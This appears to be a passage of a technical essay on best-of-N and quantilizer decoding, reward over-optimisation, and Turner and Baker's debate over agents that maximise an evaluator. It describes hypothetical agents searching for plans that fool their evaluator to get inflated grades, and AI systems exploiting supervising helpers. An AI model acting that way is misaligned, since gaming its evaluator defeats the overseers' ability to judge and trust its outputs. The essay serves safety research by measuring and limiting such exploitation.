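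Picking at random from the top fraction q of the base model's answers, as ranked by the critic, makes no answer more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base model. If harm is measured on a scale that never goes below zero, expected harm therefore rises by at most a factor of 1/q, even if nobody has identified the harm. For example, if one in 10,000 of the base model's answers would cause serious harm, picking from the top tenth gives at most a one in 1,000 chance of a harmful one, however badly the critic misjudges them.

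The same limit applies to success. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, picking from the top sixteenth of its outputs solves it at most 1.6% of the time. The guarantee is also useful only if the base model's rate of harm is so low that 16 times that rate is still acceptable.

Best-of-16 and a quantilizer with q = 2/17 both return answers that rank, on average, at the 94th percentile of the critic's scores. The quantilizer makes no answer more than 8.5 times as likely as it is under the base model, compared with 16 times for best-of-16. But the quantilizer has the higher KL divergence, at 2.14 nats compared with 1.84, so a developer who compared only the divergences would choose best-of-16 despite its weaker bound.

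Sriraman and Block derive the same rule by analyzing win rates. To approximate it, the decoder draws N answers and picks one at random from the k best. An answer has to appear among the N draws and then be picked with probability 1/k, so it becomes at most N/k times as likely. If k grows in proportion to N, this limit stays fixed and extra samples don't increase the risk. Sriraman and Block prove that the rule keeps the optimal guarantee for win rate, but the developer still has to choose the fraction k/N.

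In the ten-step example, the factors multiply. The table shows the result for 16 candidates per step.

| Rule at each step | Average percentile of the chosen step | Largest factor after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 94 | 1.1 trillion |
| Random pick from the best 2 | 91 | 1.1 billion |
| Random pick from the best 4 | 85 | 1 million |
| Random pick from the best 8 | 74 | 1,024 |
| Random pick from the best 12 | 62 | 18 |

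The step-by-step decoder gives about the same protection as best-of-16 with whole answers only if it drops no more than the worst four candidates at each step. These factors are worst cases that a text reaches only if the critic favours it at every step. But a developer who needs a guarantee against rare, harmful output should probably use the critic to choose among whole answers.

### Setting the search strength from true scores

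Developers can't use any of these theories to choose N, because the theories depend on quantities such as C, p and the critic's error on rare texts. In practice, developers can instead measure the true result at several strengths. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes HedgeTune, a method that needs only pairs of critic scores and true scores for a sample of answers.

If a decoder picks answers with weight exp(strength · u), where u is the answer's percentile by critic score, increasing the strength raises the average true score as long as the true score and u have a positive covariance among the answers the decoder currently picks. The best strength is where that covariance reaches zero.

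In one test, researchers reversed the critic's ranking for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. Softer selection, with its strength tuned, then earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-N at about 50 samples and above. In another test, some trained reward models conflicted with the true reward from the start, and the best setting was no search.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as the search gets stronger. The theorem is stated for any true reward, which can't be right. Suppose an answer is correct only if the critic's score for it lies between the 20th and 50th percentiles or between the 90th and 99th. Accuracy then falls, rises and falls again, from 39% for a single answer to 36% for the best of three, 71% for the best of 24 and 37% for the best of 100. The theorem does hold if quality rises with the critic's score up to some percentile and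 falls after it. A developer can't be sure that quality follows this pattern, so testing the whole range of search strengths is safer than stopping at the first decline.

For best-of-N, one pool of answers is enough to test every N:

1. Collect problems with known answers, chosen as in the test for exploitation, and set half of them aside.
2. Choose the largest N worth testing. If the base model is right with probability γ, then (1/γ) · log(1/δ) answers include a correct one with probability at least 1 − δ, as Hanneke and colleagues note. At γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, that is 23 answers, and a larger N adds little except on harder problems.
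3. For each problem in the first half, have the base model write several times that many answers. Record the critic's score and the true score of each.
4. Sort each pool of n answers from lowest to highest score. The answer in position k wins a random draw of N with probability C(k−1, N−1)/C(n, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the true scores with these weights gives the expected result for each N.
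5. Choose the smallest N whose result is within one standard error of the best. This saves computation and leaves a margin in case the critic is less accurate on users' questions.
6. Measure that N on the second half. The result on the first half is probably too high, because picking the best of several noisy results is another case of the optimiser's curse.

A step-by-step search can't reuse one pool, because each choice changes the prefixes that follow, so the developer has to run the decoder separately at each selection strength. The developer can reasonably keep 16 candidates per step and vary how many of the best ones the decoder picks from at random. Going from 12 to 1 covers the range from weak to very strong selection. If people have to supply the true scores, they can judge only the answers that each setting returns.

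The setting should also suit the kind of question. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, best-of-N accuracy with one reward model peaked at 79.3% on GSM8K and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, accuracy with the same reward model fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. A developer who serves both kinds of question needs a separate N for each, and has to repeat the test whenever the base model or the critic changes.

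## Whether to build systems that maximise a critic at all

The remedies so far limit the damage but leave the planner searching for high scores. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, argued that developers of advanced AI should stop building systems that maximise a critic. *Don't Design Agents Which Exploit Adversarial Inputs* (Turner and Baker, 2022) sets out the argument, and Turner developed it in two further essays. Turner and Baker had in mind agents far more capable than any text decoder, but a value-guided decoder also combines a planner with a critic, so it can be used to test some of their claims.

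### An agent that aims at the grade

Turner and Baker imagine an AI that is supposed to make as many diamonds as possible. Its actor proposes plans, and its evaluator predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. If training works as intended, the actor aims to find the plan with the highest grade, which is not the same as making diamonds. If a plan would produce no diamonds but make the evaluator return an enormous number, the actor prefers it and has reason to look for more like it.

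They illustrate this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She can make him care about working hard, or make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. At first the result is the same. Then the boy who cares about her judgement notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher, and that she rates plans slightly higher when they keep him near the teacher. A far cleverer version of him works out that certain scribbles on a blackboard would make her rate a plan at 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The boy who cares about hard work has no reason to search for such scribbles.

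*Don't Align Agents to Evaluations of Plans* (2022), Turner's second essay, clarifies that the argument is about what the finished agent aims at when it plans. It doesn't concern the grades that developers give during training, or agents that tamper with the evaluator's hardware. The evaluator may even be hypothetical, as when an agent looks for plans that Albert Einstein would rate highly.

### Too many plans to grade

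The argument also depends on how many plans there are. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 plans. Suppose the evaluator overrates only one plan in a billion, but always scores those plans highest. An exhaustive search would find 100 billion of them and choose one, whereas a random sample of 16 plans would include one about once in 60 million tries.

The ten-step decoder is somewhere in between. It scores only 160 candidate steps, but repeated selection can make a text up to a trillion times as likely as under the base model. In the worst case, where the critic favours the text at every step, that is enough to make a one-in-a-billion text routine.

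Turner personally estimates a chance of about 95% that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against a planner of similar ability, and about 90% even if the evaluator is somewhat cleverer than the planner. Turner argues that checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but not when the inventor knows how the checker works and designs the plan to fool it. Turner and Baker also doubt Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction, because a wide enough search would find the flaws in its prior. They doubt quantilizers too, and ask which distribution of plans one would start from. For text, the base model is at least a partial answer to that question.

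A reader pointed out that an evaluator can't be exploited if it gives 1 to a single exact plan and 0 to every other plan. Turner agreed and narrowed the claim to real-world plans that do what the designers wanted and that they could not have specified themselves.

Lean proofs show why the restriction to the real world matters. A search can find a proof that nobody could have written down beforehand. However hard the search worked, the checker's verdict holds unless the checker has a bug or someone stated the theorem wrongly. The checker examines the whole proof, while a plan's grade is a prediction about events outside the text. In a Lean system, the critic's errors therefore waste computation but can't get an invalid proof accepted.

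### An agent that pursues the thing itself

Turner's alternative is an agent that values diamonds rather than high grades. In a third essay, Turner describes values as influences on decisions that build up during training. A person who likes candy has thousands of these influences, such as a tendency to make candy a subgoal when they are hungry and their current plan could lead to some. Losing one doesn't stop the person from liking candy, so the influences don't have to be perfect. The influences also affect which plans the agent considers next. An agent that values diamonds and understands its own thinking would predict that searching for plans that trick it would produce few diamonds, so it wouldn't do so.

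Turner quotes a related suggestion by Vivek Hebbar. Suppose the agent uses its own evaluator to rate the plan "search widely and do whatever scores highest". If the evaluator accounts for its own weaknesses, it will predict that the top-scoring option is overrated and give this plan a low score. Turner likes the comment but sees no need for Hebbar's assumption that the evaluator approximates some ideal measure of value.

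Hebbar's agent would need a good deal of information about its own errors. In the earlier example with familiar and unfamiliar candidates, an agent that had information about the size of the errors would search less. A decoder doesn't have this information, so the developer has to limit the search.

### Has the conflict only moved?

One reply is that the alternative has the same conflict elsewhere. In an exchange that Turner reproduces, a commenter called tailcalled imagines that the boy who values hard work reads about neurosurgery, concludes that an operation would make him more hard-working, asks a friend to perform it, and dies. Turner accepts that this could happen and that it is the same kind of error, but answers that the boy wasn't looking for the error.

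Turner also concedes that one of an agent's values can mislead another. For example, a taste for luxury might lead an agent to consider buying a golden laptop, and to stress how the purchase helps the economy so that the plan also appeals to its altruism. Turner expects this to stop once an agent is clever enough to negotiate between its own values, but offers no evidence for that.

The objection is stronger if we consider the agent together with its designers. Suppose the agent's idea of a diamond differs slightly from theirs. Some of the plans it finds will then do well by its own idea and badly by theirs. The agent doesn't regard these plans as mistakes, so its motive to avoid mistakes doesn't protect the designers. Turner replies that this would no longer be the optimiser's curse, and that a child who likes mocha isn't searching for ways to differ from a parent who likes latte. That is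 fair for small differences in taste. But Turner agrees that an agent with badly wrong values, such as one that wants only paperclips, would be a disaster, so the argument depends on how accurately training can instil values.

### The alternative also has to survive training

Commenters argued that the mother might end up with a son who values difficulty, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, developers who mistook pictures of diamonds for diamonds would reward the wrong thing. Turner's claim that values can lose a piece without harm doesn't address these cases, because the values are directed at the wrong thing.

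Defenders of Turner answered that an agent built around an evaluator faces the same difficulty and a second one, because its developers have to get the planner to maximise the evaluator's score and also build an evaluator that the planner can't exploit. Turner's later essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* calls robust grading unnecessary, extremely hard and unnatural. But the number of problems doesn't settle which design is safer, since two small errors can do less harm than one large one.

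The evidence from language models supports the commenters. The dialogue system that Eisenstein and colleagues trained against an ensemble of reward models doesn't use them when it generates text, but it still learned to produce the lists that they overrated. So removing a critic from the decoder doesn't remove its errors if the same critic supplied the training signal. Turner's proposal would reward an agent for collecting real diamonds. The nearest equivalent for text is a proof checker or an answer key, and many tasks have neither.

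Turner advises against agents that aim at approval, but says explicitly that the argument doesn't cover approval used as a training signal. MONA, the training method that David Lindner of Google DeepMind discusses with Filan (2025), uses approval in this second way, so its success doesn't contradict Turner or show that an agent can safely aim at approval.

### Using an evaluator without aiming at it

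Turner's objection applies only to actors that mainly or only optimise an evaluator's output, as a clarification added in December 2022 explains. It doesn't apply to someone who thinks of five things to do with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, because that person uses an evaluator only to choose a pleasant day.

It is hard to say exactly which planners count as maximising a critic. Turner's own sketch of a safe planner starts with an empty plan, samples five changes to it, keeps any change that raises the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats until it finds no improvement. Commenters asked why this doesn't count as optimising an evaluator's output, and Turner admitted to having no satisfactory definition.

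The optimiser's curse does not depend on the planner's aim. A planner that keeps every improvement it finds ends up with the highest-scoring plan it tried. If the critic's errors are independent, its choice after 100 plans is as overrated as if it had scored 100 plans and picked the best.

The aim can change which plans the planner considers. One commenter compared two ways of finding a picture that a face classifier scores highly. An unrestricted search for the highest score may find a picture that isn't a face. The commenter predicted that drawing 10,000 pictures from an image generator and keeping the five that score highest would still give pictures of faces, because the generator rarely produces anything else. A decoder that samples from a base model works in the second way.

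### An evaluator that keeps up

Developers might also improve the evaluator whenever the planner improves, but Turner and Baker doubt that this would work. They suspect that a person who grades plans isn't secure against an equally clever person who wants only a high grade, and they see no reason why making both cleverer would help.

Commenters thought this assumes a simple, fixed evaluator and an enormous range of plans. An evaluator could keep learning as the range of plans grows, and it could reject a plan as suspicious regardless of the result it predicts. It would only have to withstand the inputs that the planner can find.

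The evidence is mixed. Retraining on the search's own output helped Liu and colleagues' critic but didn't stop TD-MPC2's critics from overestimating value. In Gao and colleagues' tests, over-optimisation set in at almost the same divergence for a larger language model, which is evidence against the idea that a more capable generator automatically exploits its evaluator more. But none of these experiments used a planner that was trying to fool the evaluator.

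### Selection without intent

The online discussion *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to Be Adversarially Robust?* covers the same dispute in terms closer to decoding. One participant argues that an agent's planning module will search for inputs that its value function overrates, and gives Monte Carlo tree search with a value network as an example. Another replies that the planner could do this but need not, because it might apply its effort in many directions and the agent has no particular reason to look for flaws in its own judgement.

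Value-guided decoding shows that a planner can find a critic's flaws without searching for them. An ordinary decoder compares the critic's scores without any information about how the critic works. The candidates come from a base model trained to predict text, and nothing in the system is meant to deceive the critic. The chosen candidates' scores are still too high on average, and enough search can make the results worse, which supports Turner's claim about search.

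Intent would still matter because it would change what the base model proposes. The table is based on the assumption that a text that fools the critic always outscores an honest one.

| How often the base model writes a text that fools the critic | Best of 16 returns one | Best of 1,000 returns one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | over 99.9% |

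Searching harder moves the system to the right in this table, and using a base model that tailors its text to score well with the critic moves it down. If the base model doesn't do this and the search is modest, the system stays near the top left, where a flawed critic does little harm.

The evidence from decoding doesn't show that every evaluator fails. In Wang and colleagues' tests, guided search beat a majority vote on average, although their critic made errors. Turner also expects little trouble when an agent chooses from a small set of actions, but predicts seriously harmful actions once each one can be as rich as three paragraphs of English. A reasoning step can be that rich, but the decoder chooses from only 16 at a time, all written by the base model.

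### Results that would count for each side

A critic that fails under extreme search is weak evidence for Turner's view, because the other side also expects that failure. The evidence would be much stronger if the useful amount of search shrank as language models and critics grew together, even with regular retraining. Developers would then have to search less with each generation, and evaluators would not be keeping up with the models they evaluate.

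Good evidence for the other side would be a critic that stays useful over the same range of search when the generator is trained specifically to find its errors. A decoder that works well with an ordinary base model isn't enough, because that model isn't trained to exploit the critic.

Turner's alternative also needs testing. One group of agents could learn from a training signal and then act without an evaluator, while another could use the same signal to train a critic and search with it. Both would get the same total compute and face tasks unlike those in training. If the agents without an evaluator get better actual results, Turner's design has an advantage. If they make the mistakes that the signal rewarded, the design has only moved the conflict into training.

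### If the base model could predict the critic

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the safety organisation FAR AI, considers when a main AI system will exploit a helper system involved in supervising it. Exploitation is more likely if the main system's training signal comes directly from the helper, or if the main system understands its own situation. It is less likely if the main system pursues a goal that hardly depends on the helper's output. The main system's abilities and computing resources also matter.

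An unmodified base model is on the safer side of this division because it wasn't trained to get high scores from the critic. Its training data may well have described how reward models favour long answers, but that information alone doesn't lead it to write for high scores. A prompt that asks for the highest possible score might lead it to do so. Training it on the critic's scores would, and so would training it repeatedly on texts that the critic selected, since those texts contain more of the critic's errors than ordinary samples do.

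A developer can check whether retraining has led the base model to write text that suits the critic's errors. They take one random answer per problem from the original model and one from the retrained version, before any selection, and compare the critic's scores with the true results. If the critic overrates the retrained version's answers by more, retraining has had this effect. The usual comparison of selected answers can't show this, because selection inflates their scores anyway.

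Staying close to the base model would also protect less if that model produced more answers that fool the critic. The quantilizer described earlier makes no text more than 8.5 times as likely as the base model does. If one in 10,000 of the base model's answers fools the critic, the quantilizer returns such an answer at most 0.085% of the time. If one in ten does, the limit is 85%, which offers little protection. A developer who retrains the base model on selected text should therefore keep the original version and measure distance from it.
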